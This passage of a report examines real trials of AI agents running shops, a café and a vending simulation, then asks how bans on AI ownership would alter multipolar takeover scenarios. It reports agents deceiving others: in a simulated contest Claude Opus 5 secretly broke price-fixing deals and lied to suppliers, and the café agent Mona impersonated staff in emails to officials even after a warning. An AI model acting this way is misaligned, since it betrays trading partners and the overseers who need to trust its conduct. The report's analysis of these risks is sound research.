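Both kinds of failure story assume that AI systems are competent at business. Critch's DAOs have to make a great deal of money before they can buy a real estate company, and an AI manager that bankrupted Brandt Cells would soon lose control of it. Running a business takes at least three abilities: doing individual tasks such as ordering stock and hiring staff, keeping the business solvent for months, and carrying on when no human is there to deal with a frozen account, an angry customer or a broken machine. By late 2026 AI systems could do most of the tasks, though they made odd mistakes. They had stayed solvent in easy conditions and lost money in harder ones, and humans had been involved to some extent in all of the best-known experiments.

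Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023 that tests AI systems by giving them real businesses to run. ClawBank's Manfred provides little evidence because its company did hardly any business.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model's instructions described it as the "owner" of a vending machine and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In this report's terms Claudius was an operator, because it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system.

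Claudius lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and its funds fell most sharply when it bought a large batch of them to sell at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when staff were 99 percent of the customers. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

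Anthropic's December follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better second phase. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It always had access to what it had paid for its stock, and it could compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have helped the business regardless of the changes to Claudius.

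Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both systems were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. This suggests that a company that supervises its AI manager with another copy of the same AI may fail to catch some of the manager's mistakes.

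Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop, and they talked the system into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Companies in the Production Web would face rivals with far more to gain from manipulating them than the reporters had.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) in June that he didn't think humans could do much better with the office machine. He may be right, but neither of Anthropic's reports describes a person running the same machine for comparison. The machine also has a captive market of office workers who already know it. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Andon Labs has since put machines in the offices of OpenAI and xAI.

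### A shop and a café that need customers

Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. Its manager, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000, a debit card and instructions to make a profit. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna found builders, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two clerks at $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times. It also kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. Mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days.

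Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Co-founder Axel Backlund said on April 22 that Luna was already making a profit (Pena, 2026, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*). But Bloomberg put the shop's losses that month at about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. In September, an SFGATE reporter quoted by Slashdot visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. Screens in the shop showed that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000.

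The true loss may be larger than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and one clerk working eight hours a day at $23 an hour would cost about $28,000 over the same period, for a total of about $65,500. Either the shop sold much more than its visitors suggest, or Andon Labs was paying some of the costs from another account.

Luna had calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, it is too low, because a shop that spent half of that on replacing stock would cover only its rent of $250 a day. One clerk's wages bring daily costs before stock to $434, so sales would have to reach about $870. These figures fit Backlund's suggestion that Luna can do each task involved in running a shop but may lack something strategic. Luna can order and price stock and arrange for someone to sell it, but the shop also needs to give people a reason to come in.

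Andon Café in Stockholm opened in the same month under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Curiosity probably accounted for some of those sales, since many customers came because an AI system was in charge. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that in May, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, although much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs. By November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's computing bill was at least as much as the café's sales revenue, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

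Mona's mistakes with stock resemble Luna's. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and, when the staff objected, proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame" (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison 2026). Mona also missed bakeries' ordering deadlines, and on those days the café had no sandwiches. Andon Labs blames the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, which makes it lose track of earlier orders.

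The losses show that success in an office, where the customers are already in the building, doesn't easily carry over to a business on the street. They don't show that Luna and Mona are worse than an average beginner, because new shops and cafés often lose money under human managers too, and nobody tested a human manager with the same budget in a similar location.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI agent manages a vending machine. In the second version, the agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. For a simulated year, it searches for suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds.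 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the score is the agent's balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

The highest result reported from the 2026 tests is Claude Opus 5's average of $11,182 in a contest between three machines that summer. Competition changes how much each machine can sell, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the scores of agents that run a machine alone. Andon Labs also set no upper limit on scores in the simulation. When it released the second version, it estimated that a good strategy could earn ten times as much as the best model of the time.

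Andon Labs' chart for the original Vending-Bench included a human baseline, and Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available Chinese model, finished above it, according to Aigazine. But a person running a simulated vending machine can't use much of what a real shopkeeper knows, such as who walks past the door.

The simulation tests whether an agent can pursue a goal over thousands of steps without losing track of it, which was a serious weakness of Claudius. It is a less demanding test of solvency. A machine that sold nothing could pay its $2 daily fee out of its $500 starting cash for 250 days. Luna's $434 a day was about the same fraction of its $100,000, but Luna also had to attract customers. In the simulation, formulas based on the season, the weather and the price determine sales, so an agent that stocks sensible products at sensible prices will have customers.

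### Price-fixing by email

The simulated contest between three vending machines bears directly on multipolar failure stories, which depend on how automated companies deal with each other. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI each ran a machine on the same busy street, and they could write to one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices when they learned that they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

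*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 won the simulation. The model entered price-fixing agreements while secretly lowering its own prices, broke 11 agreements in all, and lied to suppliers. Daily Sabah notes that in earlier simulation runs, a Claude model promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about what competitors charged.

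As far as these reports show, the models tried to collude without anyone telling them to, but they were bad at it. This helps customers, because a cartel whose members cheat doesn't keep prices high for long. But it weakens Critch's hope that companies might bargain their way out of a race, since an agreement to slow down would achieve little if each AI manager broke it as soon as it benefited from doing so. In version 1d, three DAOs divide the planet between them and keep to the deal, which the agents in this contest don't look capable of doing.

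The broken promises between the agents running vending machines are limited evidence, though. A price-fixing agreement is illegal in most countries, so no court would have enforced it, and the contest rewarded only money. Real companies sue over broken contracts and stop dealing with firms that cheat them. The agents may also have behaved worse because no real person stood to lose anything. But Mona's conduct with real officials was also worrying. While applying for a license to sell alcohol, it emailed the authorities in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it thought they would take a human more seriously. After a warning it promised to stop, but it soon sent another email in a different employee's name, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*.

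### The people in the background

Each of these businesses depends on people for things that the AI system can't do or isn't allowed to do, although news reports often describe the businesses as autonomous.

| Business | Money and legal papers | Physical work | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Staff made the purchases, because Claudius had no access to payments in its second phase | Staff delivered goods and filled the fridges | Staff stopped the onion contract, and took back control when Claudius announced that a customer had become chief executive |
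| Andon Market | Andon Labs holds the lease, got the permits, employs the clerks and sorts out their pay | Two clerks at first | Someone had to remind Luna of its own rules on lateness before it dismissed a clerk |
| Andon Café | People registered the business and filed its taxes | Baristas | Staff told Mona to stop writing in their names |

The dismissal at Andon Market shows how an AI system can do a task and still need help. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the clerk had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had written a lateness policy but forgotten it. Felix, another clerk, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because doing so would leave the shop unattended. He also called Luna a decent manager and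 praised its flexibility when staff need time off.

Felix probably makes Luna look more competent than it is by using his judgment about which instructions to follow. Luna mistakes an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster, and if Felix carried out every instruction, he would have to keep trying to remove it. Companies that replaced their clerks with obedient robots would lose this kind of correction.

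Identity checks also limited what the agents could do. Swedish businesses rely heavily on BankID, a digital identity system that Mona couldn't use. Mona therefore chose suppliers that didn't ask for BankID, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, tportal reports. When nobody would waive the check, it asked a human for help. Mona could still run the café despite this practical barrier to ownership, but had fewer suppliers to choose from and perhaps got a worse deal.

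The agents don't maintain the computers they run on either. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said that Andon Labs handles all its computing and back-end systems, and that it couldn't see every detail of them. A language model's account of how it runs isn't reliable, but this one matches how Andon Labs describes the project. If Andon Labs stopped paying the computing bill, Luna would stop working that day, even if the shop still had money in its account.

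Vending-Bench leaves all of this out. Its agent begins the year with a machine, a bank account and a computer to run on, and no landlord or tax office asks who is in charge. A high score is evidence that a model can plan, bargain and keep track of money for a long time. It shows almost nothing about whether the model could find a new bank if its account were closed, or find someone to defend it in court. A direct test would have an agent run a working business for a year, paying for its own computing and getting no help from its developers.

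Andon Labs may soon produce more evidence, though not of that kind. In September it announced Pion, an agent with access to email, telephone and banking that is designed to run any company. It also opened a waiting list for people who want Pion to run their business. They would still own the business and could step in when something went wrong.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year because its models and tools improved. Luna started on a weaker model than the one that won the vending contest. A future system may well learn to choose stock that people want.

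For now, poor performance is a bigger obstacle for a company without a human owner than for one with an owner. Ruth Brandt could keep an AI manager that lost money for six months, top up the account and correct the worst mistakes, as Andon Labs does. An LLC with no members has nobody to do that. It has to earn enough to cover its computing as well as its rent, and on many days Mona's café doesn't take in enough to cover the computing alone.

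## How each story changes if AI systems cannot own firms

Better models will probably remove the practical barriers that now hold back Luna and Mona, which would leave only the legal and financial ones. Suppose governments made those much stronger than they are today. We can then go back through the failure stories and check which steps of each plot would still happen under four rules, each of which adds to the ones before it:

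1. No AI system may hold title to anything, including money, land and shares.
2. Every company must name a human who is personally liable for the harm it does.
3. Banks, computing providers and sellers of land may deal with a company only after verifying that it has a human owner.
4. That owner must actually review the company's major decisions.

This section assumes for now that nobody gives a false name or hides behind a nominee, but that governments can still repeal the rules. A step in a story is blocked if it can't happen as written, even if it could happen with a human owner. It is slowed if it requires finding a person or waiting for one.

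### Stories that already have human shareholders

Rule 1 changes nothing in version 1a of the Production Web, because companies own all the property there and the AI systems only manage it. An AI manager at Brandt Cells could build factories and reinvest all the profits without owning any property. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) imagines a man who entrusts an AI system with his intellectual property or his nonprofit, and warns that the line between managing someone's property and having your own "can dissolve quickly in practice".

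Rule 3 does no more than rule 1, since every company in 1a could show a bank its human shareholders. When the companies later switch from banks to digital currencies, auditors lose the record of payments, and knowing the owners' names wouldn't restore it.

Rule 2 might slow the last stage of 1a, if the courts still have any power over the companies by then. Directors today rarely pay out of their own pockets for harm that a company does, so personal liability would give the overwhelmed boards a strong reason to worry. Critch writes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that it is hard or impossible to make a legal case against companies that sell so much so cheaply, because antitrust law follows a consumer welfare standard, under which courts mainly consider whether a company's conduct hurts its customers. But a town that has lost its drinking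 water could sue over the water without relying on antitrust law, and rule 2 would let it sue a person as well as a company.

Rule 4 changes 1a much more. Companies in 1a that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so no board can safely slow down alone. Rule 4 would make every company wait for its owner before a large deal or a switch to a new currency, so none would lose customers by waiting.

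The effect depends on which decisions count as major. If Ruth Brandt spends ten minutes on each decision, she can review 48 in an eight-hour day. If Brandt Cells makes 10,000 deals a day, she can review fewer than one in 200. The law could require her to review only deals above $1 million, but her purchasing system once spent $2 million in forty orders of $50,000 each, and she would not have had to review any of them.

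She would also have to understand what she was approving. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, many human reviews were approvals with no comment. Ruth could ask an AI system of her own to check the manager's proposals, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent individual people. But *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a later post by one of the paper's co-authors, argues that such delegates would help only marginally, mainly by keeping companies and states from being the only ones with good representation. A delegate that ran on the same model as the manager might share its blind spots, as Claudius's AI boss did.

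Version 1c unfolds like 1a until some countries loosen their regulations to attract automated companies. They would probably drop rule 4 first, because it costs companies the most. The rules can't prevent this, because governments themselves are removing them. Rule 4 therefore delays 1c for as long as all the countries keep it.

### The DAOs need somebody's name

Version 1d, in which DAOs grow rich through trade and then buy companies, becomes difficult much earlier, because under rule 1 a DAO can't own the GasCoin it earns. Someone could put the DAO inside a company with no members, which would then hold the money, but rule 2 makes that harder because a person has to accept liability for a program he may be unable to control.

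Rule 3 stops most of the plot, because the DAOs depend on buying computing power almost from the start. A DAO with no human owner could buy it only from sellers willing to break the law. The anonymous news sites need computers too, so the hosting company would know who owned the sites even if readers didn't.

A DAO could get around the rule by buying controlling shares in a real estate company, which would give it control of the company's land. Lawmakers would need to cover share purchases too. Even without that change, the DAO would have trouble paying, since most sellers want ordinary money and the DAO couldn't open a bank account.

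Rule 4 would matter most near the end, when three DAOs build factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more a day, so one becomes six after a day and 36 after two. If none of them ran out of resources, the total after ten days would be

6^10 ≈ 60 million

If the law required a person to study each new factory before approving it, that person might approve one or two a day. But if the law treated the whole program as a single decision, one signature could approve every factory. The DAOs could also ignore the law, since by this stage in the story armed drones have already visited heads of state.

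The rules would have to work in roughly the first six months, when even a short delay could be valuable. In Critch's story, the DAOs arrange for mines and fortified buildings before anyone can organize opposition. At first, only well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice how much business the DAOs influence. Under rule 3, every computing provider would have a list of the owners.

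Version 1d therefore changes the most of the three, but only if nobody owns the DAOs, and Critch leaves open whether anyone does. If the DAOs' developers came forward, passed an identity check and accepted liability, rules 1 to 3 would have no further effect, and 1d would become a faster version of 1a.

### Alexander's fund, steel loop and taxi app

Under rules 1 to 3, the battery company in *Ascended Economy?* could still replace its inventor, workers and chief executive. The rules affect the algorithm-controlled fund that buys the company slightly more, because someone has to accept liability for the fund. Alexander expects such funds to beat Wall Street partly because they don't pay human managers a large share of the gains. Rule 4 would reduce that advantage by requiring a person to do some of the work. It would also have to specify which person, since a saver with $500 in the fund won't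 study its investments.

The companies that swap steel for mining robots need land, so rule 3 would give each of them a human owner. An owner could still be too passive to notice that she never received a dividend. Under rule 4 she would find out at her first review and would probably end the arrangement. Alexander mentions that a rich person could set up such a loop on purpose, but he can't see why anyone would want to.

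The ride-hailing app breaks the law from the beginning and has no company, so rules 2 and 4 don't apply to anyone. Rule 3 would make it illegal to sell the app computing power. The police could enforce that against a large provider, but the app pays a bounty to anyone who will run it, including people with a spare computer at home.

| Story and step | Rule 1: no AI title | Rule 2: liable human | Rule 3: verified owner | Rule 4: real review |
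|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: software runs companies that trade at machine speed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Slowed |
| 1a: companies leave the banks | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Slowed |
| 1a: factories use up farmland and water | Untouched | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed |
| 1c: automated banks serve the companies | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Slowed |
| 1c: countries loosen their rules | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
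| 1d: DAOs earn and keep GasCoin | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed |
| 1d: DAOs buy computing power | Slowed | Slowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 1d: DAOs acquire land and real estate companies | Slowed | Slowed | Blocked, if the rule covers shares | Blocked, if the rule covers shares |
| 1d: factories cover the Earth, if the plot gets this far | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Alexander: the battery company automates | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Slowed |
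| Alexander: a fund with no humans involved buys it | Untouched | Slowed | Slowed | Blocked |
| Alexander: steel and mining robots | Untouched | Slowed | Slowed | Blocked |
| Alexander: ride-hailing app | Blocked on paper | Blocked on paper | Slowed in practice | Slowed in practice |

### What a passive owner adds

The first three rules don't require an owner to do anything. Suppose the AI manager at Brandt Cells poisons a river, and Ruth, who owns the company, hasn't opened the manager's reports for a year. The people downstream could sue the company whether or not anyone owned it, so her ownership may seem to make no difference.

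But a court can also order Ruth to stop the manager, and jail her for contempt if she refuses. If the company has moved its money into a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody can reach, rule 2 would let the court freeze her savings and her house. This would partly undo limited liability, so some people would refuse to start companies.

Ruth can also use her 60 percent of the votes to close the company without proving that it did anything wrong. To close a company with no owner, officials would normally need legal grounds and a court case. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who disliked her AI manager's goals might take all the company's assets as dividends and wind it up. Ownership therefore gives people a lawful way to stop the company, but it works only if the machines obey.

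*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the law now deals with harm by an AI agent through its principal, the person or company it acts for. This approach fails if somebody sets up an agent to act on its own behalf, or if the agent outlives its principal. Thad Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill against AI personhood, has a similar concern. He wants courts to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Route Fifty, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025).

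A known owner is also easier to tax. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated service that prepares tax returns for people on low incomes. If nobody can trace its owner, its earnings may go untaxed, and it can undercut services that pay tax. The economist Tyler Cowen had already pointed out that people might program an AI system to do what they want, give up ownership of it and enjoy its services tax-free.

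Suppose two such services each earn 12 percent a year on their assets and reinvest it, but one pays a quarter of its earnings in tax and so grows by only 9 percent. After 20 years the untaxed service is about 1.7 times as large. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds no reason why competition would push AI systems towards owning capital, but tax avoidance is at least one reason for businesses to shed their human owners. A registered company owes tax on its profits whoever owns it, though, so only businesses that the authorities can't find would benefit.

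Fagan would give ownerless AI systems new owners instead of banning them. If only one person or company used the server the software ran on, that user would own the software. If it ran on a large cloud provider's computers, whoever first decrypted it and took custody would own it. If the software was worth less than the cost of capturing it, the government or a charity could pay a bounty.

Alexander's ride-hailing app would then belong to whoever broke into it, and the new owner could add the checks on drivers' criminal records that a government might demand. But hackers could also break into businesses that did have owners, and give the excuse that they couldn't find them. A very capable AI system would also defend itself, so the method would work best on the least dangerous systems.

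### Who takes the AI owner's place

AI systems can cause some kinds of harm without owning anything. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The stories that involve land and factories do require someone to hold those assets, and if AI systems can't, there are several substitutes for AI ownership.

The cheapest option is a nominee like Colin Marsh. He satisfies rule 1 because the shares are in his name, and he passes rule 3's identity check because he is a real person. But rule 2 would make him liable for every battery fire, so he might ask for a much larger fee or start asking questions about the factory. An AI system would do better to choose someone with no savings to lose. Under rule 4, inspectors would catch a nominee only if they asked him to explain his decisions, and even then the system could write his answers.

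Companies could also register somewhere with looser rules. *Married to the Wrong Idea*, an attack on the Ohio bill by the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center, warns that a ban on AI ownership in one state could drive blockchain entrepreneurs elsewhere. The group is worried about lost business, but the same move would let a company escape the ban. Rule 3 is harder to avoid this way, at least for land, because a factory has a fixed location and local officials can demand its owner's name no matter where the company is registered.

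The last substitute is a few very rich humans. This seems the most likely, because it doesn't require anyone to lie or leave the country. Arbel and colleagues think there is a good chance the returns from AI will go to the few companies that develop and own it.

In version 1d, suppose a developer legally owns the DAO that buys the real estate companies. By the end of the first year he owns farms that feed much of humanity. He needs air and water, so he has good reason to stop the factories before they cover the planet. If his AI systems still obey him, people survive and one man has enormous power over them. If they don't, legal ownership gives him little control, and the story ends as Critch wrote it.

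*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds this kind of outcome more convincing than one in which everybody loses power. The people who own capital and control AI systems let competition continue, and everyone else gradually loses influence without anyone having to seize power. The post doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power too, as long as their AI systems were aligned, because they would have truthful advisers and be few enough to make a deal. A ban on AI ownership does nothing to prevent this outcome, though rule 3 might help a little because the government would know whom to tax.

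### How long the rules would last

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence, including restrictions on AI ownership, to be mostly stopgaps. They argue that such limits usually sacrifice something valuable, and the more they sacrifice, the more people gain by getting around them. A company, for example, may delegate decisions to AI systems regardless of the law. The limits also work badly unless most countries adopt them. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies.

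Version 1c comes close to illustrating the second reason. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* supports the first by saying that fully automated arrangements may be faster and more efficient than those with a human in the loop. It adds that markets will do little to correct this, because harms such as losing control over your own life hardly count as business risks.

Enforcement could also be a problem. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that it becomes "dizzyingly circular" to steer AI agents through rules and institutions that AI agents themselves build and run. Under rule 4, for example, Ruth's AI manager would write the reports that she reviews, and an inspector might use another AI system to decide whether her review was good enough.

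The best reply to the first reason is that the four rules burden businesses to very different degrees. Rule 1 places almost no burden on an honest business, because an owner can let an AI system run her whole company and lose nothing by keeping the shares in her own name. Rule 3 requires some paperwork. Rule 2 is more expensive, because the person who accepts liability will want insurance or a high salary, and rule 4 delays every large decision. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe should therefore weaken rule 4 quickly, while rule 1 could last for decades. But rule 1 changes the stories least, and only rule 4 changes 1a much.

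Rules against AI systems owning firms might also be enough if they lasted only until alignment improved. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss of influence, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to understand the problem and use powerful AI systems to solve it. It also argues that AI systems are unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of them would be working on alignment for years. They might be aligned well enough for their progress to build on itself, or so badly misaligned that people faced an ordinary AI takeover instead.

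Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they call such limits potentially important steps towards better solutions. But Critch's stories suggest that people may not use the extra time well. In 1a, people don't agree that the companies are a threat until it is too late to stop them. Rule 4 might add several more years, but people would be comfortable during that time, and few would see any reason to act.
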